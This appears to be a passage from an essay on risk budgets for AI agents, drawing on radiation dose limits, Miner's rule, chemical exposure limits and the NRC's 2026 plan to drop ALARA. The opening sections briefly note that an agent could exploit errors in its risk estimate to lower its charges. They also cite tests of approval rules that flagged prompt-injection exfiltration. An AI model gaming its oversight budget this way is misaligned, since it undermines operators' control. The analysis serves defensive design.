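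Bengio and colleagues propose a cautious method for finding such a bound. The system considers many theories about how the world works and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence better. It discards the least plausible ones and takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If the true theory was among the original candidates, the true chance of harm is no higher than this figure, with a stated level of confidence.

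In their experiment with exploding options, guardrails that kept many theories rejected almost everything. Guardrails that kept few overestimated the danger of many safer options, but usually underestimated the danger of options with a 50% chance of an explosion. A budget based on those estimates would count too much risk for safe actions and too little for dangerous ones.

The bound also depends on a model of everything the action might affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that engineers have built such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but may be unable to do so for systems that deal with people or the economy, as most agents that send emails and make purchases do. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate, which would let it manipulate the charge.

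Even a perfect bound would leave out the size of the harm, because the method treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't. A 1% chance of losing $100 could count the same as a 1% chance of losing a hospital's database. An operator would have to define how serious an outcome must be to count, and might need separate budgets for different severity levels.

Wang's Progressive Risk Vesting needs upper bounds of this kind but still has no tested way to find them. Other recent budgets use simpler charges. For now, a published list of charges by type of action is more practical because outsiders can inspect it and operators can correct it.

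### One budget or several

A clinic could try to measure data disclosure and lost money in the same unit by pricing each record. At $50 a record, the misdirected email would cost $250,000. An insurer might find that figure useful, but it would measure the clinic's loss and leave out most of what the patients lost.

A single budget would also let agents do more of one kind of harm if they did less of another. If the clinic's agents bought nothing for a month, they could disclose more records. Effective dose allows similar trades between the lungs and the thyroid, but both doses affect the same person and add to the same kind of risk, whereas lost money and leaked records usually hurt different people.

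Radiation protection uses more than one scale for injury. Effective dose mainly tracks cancer risk, so separate limits protect the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye from direct tissue damage. Harrison and colleagues recommend stating those limits in absorbed dose, without the weights designed for cancer.

Separate budgets are therefore the better choice for disclosure and money. An action that involves both should draw on both budgets, and go ahead only if each has enough left. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for charges with several parts when losses have no common unit, but they tested only money. Chen's contracts also allow separate accounts for different categories of action. The drawback is that separate budgets require more limits and create more ways for useful work to be stopped.

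A disclosure budget could count the records that leave the organisation, with sensitive records counting for more. It would also have to cover actions that seem only to read data, because a request for a web page can carry private data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this on recorded runs of an agent. Once the agent had read any data, the rule required approval for every later action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list.

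The rule flagged the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, which required approval only for actions that change something, flagged 18. The stricter rule caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule required approval 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times, so the added protection created little extra work for approvers. Both rules interrupted each harmless run about 1.6 times on average.

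## When is it right to add exposures together?

A clinic can keep separate ledgers for money and disclosed records, but each ledger still adds up its entries. The total is a good guide to harm only if the order, timing and combination of the entries make little difference. Scientists have tested this additivity assumption for decades on radiation, metal and chemicals.

### Why radiation doses add

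Radiation limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. If a is the extra risk per sievert, two doses D₁ and D₂ add a risk of:

a × D₁ + a × D₂ = a × (D₁ + D₂)

A regulator can then keep one running total and ignore how the worker reached it, because ten doses of 1 mSv add as much risk as one dose of 10 mSv.

Adding exposures together doesn't work for other dose responses. Suppose that anything below 10 mSv a year did no harm. A worker who received 9 mSv a year for 20 years and one who received 180 mSv in a single year would both have 180 mSv on record, but the first would have no extra risk, while the second might have a good deal.

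Much of the evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses all at once. Cells may repair damage better when it arrives slowly, so scientists divide the risk per sievert by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor" for small or slow doses, which the ICRP sets at 2. After this correction, risk still rises in a straight line with small doses, so they can be added together, but each millisievert of a large, sudden dose carries about twice the risk of a millisievert from a small or slow one. The NRC calls the factor's value uncertain and partly a matter of judgement, and notes that it has had no practical effect on recommended limits.

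### Evidence from nuclear workers

*Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on people who received their doses slowly. The study, known as INWORKS, followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom 28,089 died of solid cancers (those outside the blood and lymph systems). The researchers compared workers of the same sex and country who had similar ages, job status and length of service. They left out each worker's most recent ten years of dose because cancers take time to develop.

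The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray of cumulative dose (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%), and a straight line fitted the data reasonably well. For gamma rays, one gray to the whole body is one sievert. Few workers receive close to a gray. The average among those with a recorded dose was about 21 milligrays (mGy), which would raise the rate by about 1%. Since about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, a small study would not detect an increase of that size.

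INWORKS found no sign that slow doses are less harmful. Among men who survived the atomic bombs as adults, the comparable estimate is 32% per sievert. Dividing this by a correction factor of 2 would predict about 16% for the workers, which is below the INWORKS interval, although the survivor estimate is imprecise. But the American Nuclear Society's *A better model?* describes a review of 29 studies, in which many of the studies that supported the linear model found less risk per unit of dose at low dose rates.

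The slope is also less certain than a single estimate can show. Among workers with doses below 100 mGy, it was 112% per gray, about twice the overall estimate. It was 20% for workers hired before 1958 and 122% for those hired later, possibly because early dosimeters were less accurate. Richardson and colleagues had no smoking records, but leaving out lung cancer reduced the overall estimate only to 46%, so smoking probably doesn't explain much of the slope.

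Poor dose records have undermined a result of this kind before. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* reports that an earlier study of 15 countries found a raised cancer risk, which was no longer statistically significant once researchers removed the Canadian data, whose dose measurements were uncertain. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* nevertheless concludes that the newer results are comparable to those from atomic bomb survivors and support continuing to use the linear model.

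### The order to reconsider

In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to reconsider the model. The order said the model and the rule based on it lacked a "sound scientific basis", as Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. That rule requires sites to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limit.

In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC dropped ALARA but kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It considered a model with a threshold dose below which cancer risk would be zero, but found no consensus that such a threshold exists. A threshold would require DNA repair to work perfectly at low doses. The NRC also cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

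ALARA follows from the model because, if every dose adds risk, every reduction has some value. The NRC complained that sites had come to reduce tiny doses whatever the cost. This complaint concerns how people responded to the total and does not weaken the case for adding doses together.

Critics object to adding doses together. Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, argue that studies have generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. They cite cells' ability to repair damage, and regions of India and Iran where natural radiation is high but cancer rates are not clearly raised. If they are right, adding up many small doses overstates the danger. They would keep the annual limit for workers, abolish the requirements that apply to doses below it, and later consider doubling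 the limit.

The biological argument is reasonable, and the NRC accepts that repair is a complication. But a study can be too small to detect the effect even if the linear model is correct, and INWORKS found an association below 100 mGy and also below 50 mGy. Below 20 mGy, its confidence interval ran from a 133% decrease per gray to a 406% increase, so the data there are compatible with harm, no effect or a benefit.

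Some critics believe that low doses protect people, an idea called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* points out that places with high natural radiation are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa area where an early report linked radon to low cancer mortality. A later study compared residents by the radon level in their homes and found no difference.

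The Breakthrough Institute's *Drawing the Line* calls the linear model a deliberately cautious policy choice rather than a validated fact, but advises against overhauling it. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also supports the NRC's decision to keep it. That decision seems right for record-keeping because no rival rule for combining doses has better evidence, although nobody has shown that the line is exactly straight at the lowest doses.

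### Metal fatigue and the order of loads

Engineers add up wear on metal with Miner's rule, which Milton Miner, an American aircraft engineer, published in 1945. They first test samples to find N, the number of cycles that the metal survives at each load. If a part then goes through n cycles at that load, it uses up n/N of its life. The rule predicts failure when the fractions for all loads add up to 1:

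n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

Suppose a part would survive 100,000 cycles at a high load or 1,000,000 at a low one. After 40,000 high cycles and 300,000 low ones, it has used 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of its life. The remaining 0.3 is enough for another 30,000 high cycles or 300,000 low ones. Real loads are irregular, so before adding, engineers use a counting method to convert the load record into separate cycles of known size.

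Miner's rule assumes only that the total determines when a part fails. Harm doesn't have to be proportional to the total, so a part at 0.7 may work perfectly well. But in tests, the total often doesn't determine when a part fails. In Miner's own tests on aluminium, parts failed at totals from about 0.6 to 1.45.

The order of the loads explains part of this spread. Smooth samples tend to fail below 1 when engineers apply high loads before low ones, because the high loads start cracks that the low loads can then extend. The samples tend to last beyond 1 when the low loads come first. But if a part is already cracked, one high load can squeeze the metal around the crack's tip, which slows the crack's growth and can lengthen the part's life.

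A sum that ignores exposures below a threshold can still underestimate damage. Many steels have a fatigue limit, a stress so low that a sound sample can survive it almost indefinitely, and a simple version of Miner's rule counts cycles below that limit as zero. Once larger loads have started a crack, however, those small cycles can extend it. Designers therefore often leave a margin by limiting the sum to well below 1, such as 0.5 for some welded joints.

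### Chemicals that add, and some that multiply

The traditional rule for a single toxic gas is named after Fritz Haber, a German chemist who studied poison gases during the First World War. Under Haber's rule, harm depends on concentration multiplied by time, so 100 parts per million (ppm) for an hour counts the same as 200 ppm for 30 minutes. The rule works best when the damage lasts and the body clears the chemical slowly.

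With many irritant gases, concentration matters more than time, so toxicologists use Cⁿ × t, where C is the concentration, t is the time and n comes from experiments. For ammonia, n is about 2, so an hour at one concentration is equivalent to 15 minutes at twice that concentration. Haber's rule would allow 30 minutes, or twice the intended toxic load. If the body clears a chemical quickly, Haber's rule can instead overstate the harm of a long exposure, because at a low concentration the chemical may never build up.

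Workplace rules use a similar sum for mixtures. If C is the concentration of each chemical and L is its separate limit, the mixture is acceptable when:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

Suppose two solvents both slow the nervous system. The air in a workshop contains 60 ppm of one, which has a limit of 100 ppm, and 30 ppm of the other, which has a limit of 50 ppm. Each is within its own limit, but together they come to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the combined limit of 1. Hygienists normally add exposures this way for chemicals that harm the same organ or system, and check unrelated chemicals separately.

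The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 extended this idea to pesticides. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add up exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home, and to consider together all pesticides that harm the body by the same mechanism. Regulators call the total exposure they will accept the "risk cup". If existing uses fill the cup, the EPA can't approve another use just because it would add little exposure.

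The EPA added exposures to organophosphate insecticides together because evidence showed that they all act in the same way, by blocking an enzyme that nerves need. It converted exposure to each one into an equivalent amount of a reference pesticide, methamidophos, and summed the results. Products from competing companies therefore counted toward the same limit.

Adding the separate risks of radon and smoking can greatly underestimate their combined risk. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies of radon in homes and estimated the risk of lung cancer by age 75.

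| | Lifelong non-smoker | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| No radon | 0.4% | 10% |
| High radon (400 becquerels per cubic metre) | 0.7% | 16% |

Radon adds 0.3 percentage points to a non-smoker's risk, and smoking adds 9.6 where there is no radon. Adding both to the starting risk gives 10.3%, but the estimate for a smoker in a high-radon home is 16%. A fixed charge for radon, based on non-smokers, would be about 20 times too low for a smoker.

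### Which AI risks can an operator add?

An AI budget has one advantage over these rules, which is that some sums hold for mathematical reasons. The main example is the sum of upper bounds on the probability of harm, which Wang's Progressive Risk Vesting uses. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, each with a 1% chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one failure is 9.6% if the failures are independent, 1% if all ten always happen together, and 10% if no two can happen together. The sum of the bounds, 10%, is at least as high as the actual chance in every case.

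The bounds can also be added when an agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, provided each bound meets Wang's condition and accounts for everything known at the time. Each approved action raises the expected number of harmful actions by no more than its bound, so if the bounds add up to at most B, the expected number for the whole task is at most B. The chance of at least one harmful action can't exceed the expected number, so it is also at most B.

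Expected losses also add, regardless of how the actions are related, but quantiles of loss don't. Suppose two independent actions each have a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise lose nothing. The 95th percentile of each action's loss is $0, because there is a 96% chance of no loss. But the chance of at least one loss across both actions is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is $10,000.

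| Measure of loss | Each action | Sum of the two | True combined figure, if independent | True combined figure, if both fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $400 | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | $8,000 | $16,000 | $10,320 | $16,000 |

This is a problem for Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's irreversibility budget, which charges a high quantile of each action's loss. If that quantile is the 95th percentile, an agent could take a hundred such actions without using any of the budget, even though the expected loss from all hundred is $40,000. This did not happen in their simulated purchases, because some loss was common and the charge was well above the average loss. The method is most likely to fail when losses are rare and severe.

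Conditional value-at-risk, in the bottom row of the table, avoids this problem. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) defines it as the expected loss in the worst cases. The sum of these averages is never lower than the true combined figure. However, an operator has to know how large the worst losses are, and most operators have few records of them.

An operator could also keep quantiles but divide the permitted chance of error among the actions, as Chen does with tolls. With two actions, each charge would use the 97.5th percentile, which in the example is $10,000. More actions would require more extreme percentiles, which are harder to estimate.

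### Harms that don't add

For some harms, the overall danger depends on the worst exposure rather than the sum. Shabadi and Alur give the example of a drone that flies through several rooms, with a different AI agent controlling it in each. They measure danger by how close the drone comes to an obstacle, so the whole flight is as dangerous as its closest approach. Adding up the near misses could make a long, careful flight look more dangerous than a short, reckless one.

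They apply the same rule to safety, fairness and privacy in general, which is too broad. If an agent emails the same medical record to the same stranger twice, the second email discloses little new information, but if it emails the records of two different patients, the harms add.

Even when only the worst action counts, the number of actions matters, because each one is another chance of a very bad result. Shabadi and Alur divide a permitted probability among the agents and look for the route with the lowest worst-case loss at that probability. In simulated control tasks similar to video games, their method stayed accurate when the agents' losses were moderately correlated, although the proof that it comes close to the best route assumes the losses are independent.

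Early actions can also make later ones more dangerous, as a high load does when it starts a crack. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* describes how an agent's actions can move a system into a risky state, which makes further risky actions more likely. The paper models this as a Markov decision process, in which the probable results of each action depend on the system's current state. It reports the effect in an experiment based on traffic monitoring.

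Suppose deleting a database table has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent loss while a backup exists, and a 5% chance once the backup is gone. If each type of action has a fixed risk value, an agent that deletes the backup and then the table might have only 0.1% counted against its budget for each deletion, although the true risk is about 5%. A controller that recalculates the risk bound before each action would count 5% for the second deletion, and the sum would be valid again.

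Recalculation protects the budget but may not protect the database. The agent could use little of its budget to delete the backup, then run out before replacing it, leaving the table exposed to mistakes by people and other agents whose actions the budget doesn't cover. The charge for deleting the backup should therefore include the risk to everyone who uses the database afterwards.

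## How is a radiation dose limit set, and when may it be exceeded?

If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators assume, then every dose carries some risk and no experiment can reveal a safe level. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. The limit then follows from a division:

dose limit = tolerated risk ÷ risk per unit of dose

The ICRP and its American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), chose to limit a worker's lifetime dose to about 1 sievert. According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), both bodies put the risk of cancer and heritable disease at about 5% per sievert, so in effect they accept a lifetime risk of about 5%. Spread over a 50-year career, 1 sievert is 20 mSv a year.

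The ICRP accordingly recommends a limit of 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. For example, a worker who received 50 mSv in the first year and 30 mSv in the second could receive only 20 mSv in total over the next three. US law sets a simpler and higher limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, which a worker may receive every year.

### A limit borrowed from other industries

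In 1991 the NRC justified its limit on the grounds that a worker's risk of dying from cancer caused by radiation on the job should be roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. Earlier American limits had rested on unstated judgements about health.

It is reasonable to compare radiation risk with the danger society already accepts in other jobs, but other industries may become safer, and scientists may revise the estimated risk per sievert. The National Academies report that in 1989, a worker who received the limit of 50 mSv a year for 50 years, or 2.5 sieverts in all, was estimated to have a 5% risk of dying from cancer as a result. The limit has stayed the same, but at the present estimate of 5% per sievert, the same career carries a 12.5% risk.

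The ICRP cut its recommended limit from 50 mSv to 20 mSv while the NRC was preparing its 1991 rules. The NRC declined to adopt the lower limit, citing its regulatory experience. In 2012, its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare the case for a lower limit.

Few workers face a risk close to 12.5%. By the same calculation, the average recorded dose among the nuclear workers Richardson and colleagues studied adds a risk of only about 0.1%.

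A regulator can limit direct tissue damage without deciding how much risk to tolerate, because such damage occurs only above some threshold and the limit can be set below it with a margin. But a yearly limit can fail to prevent damage that builds up over several years. The ICRP puts the threshold for harm to the lens of the eye at about 0.5 gray, which is 50 rem for gamma rays, and the NRC allows 15 rem a year. The NCRP has recommended 5 rem. The NRC kept 15 rem because it considers the new evidence preliminary and the limit is less than half the threshold. If lens damage does accumulate, a worker who received 15 rem every year would pass the threshold in the fourth year.

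### Annual limits as portions of a lifetime

The NRC describes its annual limits on cancer risk as essentially "fractionated lifetime totals". It considers a worker's lifetime exposure impractical to measure, so it controls the total year by year. On this view, the annual limit of 5 rem is not the point where a dose becomes dangerous. A worker who receives 6 rem one year and 2 rem the next has the same added risk as one who receives 4 rem in both, although only the first has exceeded the limit.

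But American law sets no lifetime limit on the total of these portions. The NCRP recommends a lifetime limit of 10 mSv multiplied by the worker's age, alongside an annual limit of 50 mSv. A worker who started at 20 and received 50 mSv every year would reach the lifetime limit at 25, with 250 mSv, and could then receive only about 10 mSv a year.

The limit for members of the public is 100 millirem (mrem) a year, or 0.1 rem. The NRC calculates its risk over a lifetime of 70 years, with 5 deaths expected for every 10,000 people who receive 1 rem:

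0.1 rem × 70 years × 0.0005 per rem = 0.0035, or 0.35%

About 20% of Americans die of cancer, so a person who received the full dose every year would have a risk of about 20.35%. By the same arithmetic, if a million people received it, there would be 3,500 extra deaths. Hardly anyone does receive the full dose, because sites calculate the dose for a hypothetical neighbour with unusually high exposure. The limit covers only the radiation that a licensed site is responsible for, not natural background or medical treatment, so it doesn't cap anyone's total dose.

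### NASA's career limit

NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) caps an astronaut's lifetime dose from spaceflight at 600 mSv, whatever their age or sex. NASA tolerates an average estimated risk of 3% that an astronaut will die of cancer caused by the radiation. It used its cancer model to find the dose at which a 35-year-old woman would reach that risk, and applied the result to everyone. The estimated risk is higher for women and for younger people, so a 55-year-old man who receives 600 mSv has an estimated risk below 3%.

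The original justification for the 3% figure no longer holds. The National Academies trace the figure to 1989, when the NCRP compared astronauts with workers in "less safe" industries such as farming and construction, whose lifetime risk of a fatal accident was between 2% and 5%. By 2000 those industries had become so much safer that the NCRP no longer considered the comparison viable. NASA kept the figure and now compares it with the cancer risks of smoking, poor diet and lack of exercise. The National Academies committee suggested that it might be time to reconsider the 3%.

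NASA previously required the risk to stay below 3% even at the top of a 95% range of uncertainty, which in practice meant keeping the average estimate to about 1%. It calculated the risk separately for each age and sex, so the dose limits ran from about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. When NASA switched to applying the 3% limit to the average estimate, the stated risk limit remained the same, but the youngest women could receive more than three times their earlier dose, and the oldest men slightly less than before.

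The National Academies committee supported the change, which would let women spend as long in space as men and bring NASA closer to the rules for workers on Earth, who also have a single dose limit. The committee cautioned that converting risk to dose is especially uncertain for space radiation, so NASA would have to keep reviewing the conversion.

Francis Cucinotta, who had led development of NASA's cancer model, objected with several colleagues in 2021. They argued that a limit in sieverts, combined with waivers for individual astronauts, came close to having no limit. They also thought the committee had paid too little attention to uncertainty about the effects of heavy particles in cosmic rays.

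The National Academies report that space agencies expect most astronauts on a Mars mission to exceed their career radiation limits, and that NASA was the only agency known to have a waiver process. NASA requires spacecraft for long missions to keep the dose from cosmic rays below 1.3 mSv a day in open space. At that rate, an astronaut would reach NASA's career limit of 600 mSv in about 460 days. If almost everyone on a crew needs a waiver, the limit no longer determines who can fly, only when NASA must ask for approval.

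### The duty to stay below the limit

A limit based on tolerated risk gives poor protection to anyone whose dose stays close to it. The duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) is meant to reduce that risk further. American rules have included this duty since 1971, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Before a repair, for example, staff at a nuclear plant consider whether shielding, a robot or a better plan would reduce workers' doses at a sensible cost. NASA applies the same duty to its missions.

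The duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) is responsible for much of the protection that the limit appears to provide. The NRC acknowledges that workers' doses rarely approach even small fractions of the limits, and attributes this to sites' efforts, which are generally based on ALARA.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would nevertheless remove ALARA, because the agency thinks the duty gives sites no clear point at which they can stop reducing doses. When the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA in 2021, it explained that sites had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. It still holds that view but has concluded that practice no longer matches it. Sites vary widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most spend far more than the NRC's benchmark.

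The proposed replacement is a "graded approach", in which a site's duties increase as the expected dose passes fixed thresholds. The NRC gives three examples for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What applies |
|---|---|
| Above 100 mrem | The site trains the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 500 mrem | The site monitors the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5 rem | The site must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |

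Training and monitoring are already compulsory at these levels. The larger change is between the thresholds, where sites must currently reduce doses as far as is reasonable. The draft rule would instead require sites to keep doses within the limits.

### A price for each rem avoided

The NRC would accept a cost test for decisions about extra protection. A site could decline a measure that costs more than $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each person-rem it avoids. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or an equivalent such as a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC calculates this figure by multiplying the value society places on preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem is about $10 million per death avoided.

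Suppose a repair would expose ten workers to 0.4 rem each, or 4 person-rem in total. Temporary shielding would halve that, avoiding 2 person-rem, which is worth $10,400 under the test. If the shielding costs $30,000, the site has an acceptable reason to do without it. If it costs $8,000, using it is justified under the test, although the draft rule doesn't clearly require it.

The guidance would list the test as one acceptable method, and sites could still spend more. For doses to the public, sites would be expected to compare costs only when the projected dose is at least 25 mrem a year, a quarter of the limit.

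In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, NRC chairman Nieh argues that clear requirements make design easier and can improve safety, especially for new reactor types. The agency says in its press release that keeping ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit.

In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects to dropping ALARA while keeping the linear model, and warns that companies may save money on shielding and let doses rise.

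The health physicists Nuclear News interviewed were more divided. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people had consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but doubted that dropping it would save much. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Bahadori called this small compared with operating costs, and suggested that workers who expected higher doses might ask for enough extra pay to cancel out the savings. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University supported the graded approach, but thought monitoring should start at 100 mrem instead of 500. She also suspected some of the changes would only replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

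A price per rem is a good answer to the NRC's complaint because it gives sites a definite point at which to stop reducing doses. It would work equally well as part of ALARA or separately, since "reasonably achievable" already implies comparing costs and benefits. The NRC considered only clarifying the term, but decided that the clarification would not last.

Its other argument is that the limits are already well below levels associated with known health effects. This argument is weaker, because the NRC itself cites evidence that any threshold for cancer would lie well below the workers' limit.

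The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, and the comment period ran until 31 August. On 27 August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the NRC was preparing to make the change. McDermott had reported in July that the agency expected to finish in the coming months and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

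### Permission to exceed the limit

In exceptional circumstances, American rules allow a site to exceed the annual limit on purpose through a "planned special exposure". A worker may then receive up to twice the limit in one year. The extra dose over the worker's lifetime may not exceed five times the annual limit, or 25 rem for whole-body dose. The site must first establish the worker's lifetime exposure history, and it must keep additional records and report the exposure to the NRC.

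No site has reported using the planned special exposure, which allows a worker to receive a dose above the annual limit, since it became available in 1991. The NRC thinks the paperwork discourages sites, which add shielding or divide a job among more workers instead. Dividing the job keeps each worker within the limit, but under the linear model it doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers. Five workers who receive 2 rem each have the same combined risk as one worker who receives 10 rem.

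A simpler explanation for at least part of the disuse may be that workers rarely approach the limit, so sites seldom need to exceed it. The NRC says the need arises occasionally, usually during maintenance, but 35 years without a case is not strong evidence that sites need an easier procedure.

### Using dose left over from earlier years

The NRC's proposed alternative is a "planned occupational dose limit extension", which would let a worker use dose that they were allowed but did not receive in recent years. A site could authorise an extension if two conditions held:

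- the worker's total for the current year and the previous four would be at most 25 rem, which is five times the annual limit;
- the worker's total for the current year would be at most 10 rem, which is twice the annual limit.

The site would have to approve the extension in writing before the worker exceeded 5 rem, and tell the worker its purpose, the expected dose and the risks. It would need complete dose records for all five years. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part, and the limit for the lens of the eye would still apply.

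Suppose a worker receives 1 rem a year for four years, and the site then uses as much dose as the draft allows.

| Year | Previous four years | Room under 25 rem | Most the worker may receive | New five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 rem | 21 rem | 10 rem | 14 rem |
| 6 | 13 rem | 12 rem | 10 rem | 23 rem |
| 7 | 22 rem | 3 rem | 5 rem | 27 rem |
| 8 | 26 rem | None | 5 rem | 31 rem |
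| 9 | 30 rem | None | 5 rem | 35 rem |

In years 5 and 6, the 10 rem cap is the stricter of the two conditions. From year 7, the worker has too little room for another extension but can still receive the ordinary 5 rem. The draft requires a check of the five-year total only when a site authorises an extension, and it excludes extension doses when applying the annual limit in later years. The five-year total can therefore reach 35 rem, although the NRC presents the scheme as a way to control multi-year averages. The ICRP's five-year limit is 100 mSv, or 10 rem.

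The NRC can fairly reply that the worker received 39 rem over the nine years and that the present rules would have allowed 45. If risk depends only on the total, moving some of the dose from one year to another does not increase the risk. Each 10 rem year adds about 0.5% to the worker's risk of dying from cancer, as would the same 10 rem spread over two years.

That argument depends on the lifetime total, which the new procedure would not check. A second worker who received 5 rem a year for twenty years before four years at 1 rem would qualify for the same extensions as the first, with 104 rem on record instead of 4. By the NRC's risk figure, those totals have already added about 5.2% to the second worker's risk and 0.2% to the first's. Martinez told Nuclear News that a year above 50 mSv didn't necessarily worry her, but that she did not see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without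 considering lifetime exposure.

Her objection is persuasive, because unused exposure can justify an exception only if the exposure record covers the full period of the risk that the limit was meant to control. An operator who set an acceptable yearly loss from AI agents, but let them exceed a daily budget after checking only the past week, would make the same mistake. The NRC's claim that lifetime exposure is impractical to measure is also hard to accept, because planned special exposures already require a lifetime history and some countries keep national dose registers.

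Martinez also worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. A worker who needs the money could then agree to an extension without choosing freely, even if the site had explained the risk correctly.

The five-year total would also change when sites must report unplanned doses. A site must now report an unplanned dose above 5 rem in a year, but under the NRC proposal it would have to file that report only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 25 rem. If poor planning gave the worker in the table 9 rem over the course of year 5, the five-year total would be 13 rem, so the site would not have to file the report. The dose would remain in the worker's record, but the NRC could miss an early sign that the site was losing control of exposures.

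## Why are short peaks limited as well as daily totals?

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits short peaks of some chemicals as well as the average over a shift, because the effects of many workplace chemicals depend on how quickly a worker is exposed. A painter may breathe a little solvent vapour all day with no obvious effect, but the same amount in ten minutes could make them dizzy enough to fall off a ladder. By contrast, if the risk of cancer from radiation depends only on a worker's total dose, the speed of exposure doesn't affect that risk.

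### An average, a short-term limit and a ceiling

The basic limit is an eight-hour time-weighted average. The employer multiplies each concentration by the hours it lasted, adds up the results and divides by eight:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

Here C is a concentration, T is its duration in hours, and E must not exceed the limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives the example of an employee exposed to a substance with a limit of 100 ppm. The employee spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 ppm and four at 50 ppm, which averages 81.25 ppm. The shift is acceptable even though exposure was above the limit for two hours. Safety+Health's *Calculating PELs and maintaining compliance* confirms that a worker's exposure may exceed the limit for limited periods if the eight-hour average stays below it.

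The limit on the average works as a daily budget. A limit of 100 ppm over eight hours allows 800 ppm-hours, and this employee used 650. Like Haber's rule, the formula counts only concentration multiplied by time, so it doesn't limit how fast the worker uses the budget. A worker who otherwise breathed clean air could use all 800 ppm-hours in 15 minutes at 3,200 ppm.

A short-term limit prevents this by capping the average over a brief period, usually 15 minutes. Suppose the substance in the example also had a 15-minute limit of 125 ppm. The two hours at 150 ppm would then exceed that limit, although the eight-hour average for the shift would still be acceptable.

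A ceiling is stricter because exposure may "at no time" exceed it, according to *Air contaminants* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. But where instant monitoring isn't feasible, employers assess the ceiling as a 15-minute average, which can hide a brief spike. With a ceiling of 5 ppm, a worker could breathe 60 ppm, 12 times the ceiling, for one minute and 1 ppm for the other 14, and the average of 4.9 ppm would still pass.

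OSHA sets three exposure limits for some substances. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gives an example with an average limit of 10 ppm, a ceiling of 25 ppm and a peak of 50 ppm. A worker's exposure may exceed the ceiling for up to 10 minutes in a shift, but may never exceed the peak. Exposure during the rest of the shift must be low enough to keep the average within 10 ppm. The table applies these limits to four invented shifts.

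| Eight-hour shift | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes at 45 ppm, the rest at 8 ppm | 8.8 ppm | Acceptable |
| 30 minutes at 45 ppm, the rest at 5 ppm | 7.5 ppm | Too long above 25 ppm |
| 2 minutes at 60 ppm, the rest at 5 ppm | 5.2 ppm | Above the 50 ppm peak |
| 12 ppm throughout | 12 ppm | Average too high |

The two shifts with the lowest averages both break a limit on peaks, so an inspector who saw only the averages would approve them.

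### Which harms need which limit

An average works well for damage that builds up slowly. Silica dust, for example, scars the lungs over years, so a dusty hour matters mainly because it adds to the total. Short-term limits are for effects that a brief high concentration can cause by itself, such as dizziness, irritation or lasting tissue damage. Ceilings are for substances that act almost immediately. Chlorine burns the airways within moments, and OSHA gives it a ceiling of 1 ppm and no eight-hour average.

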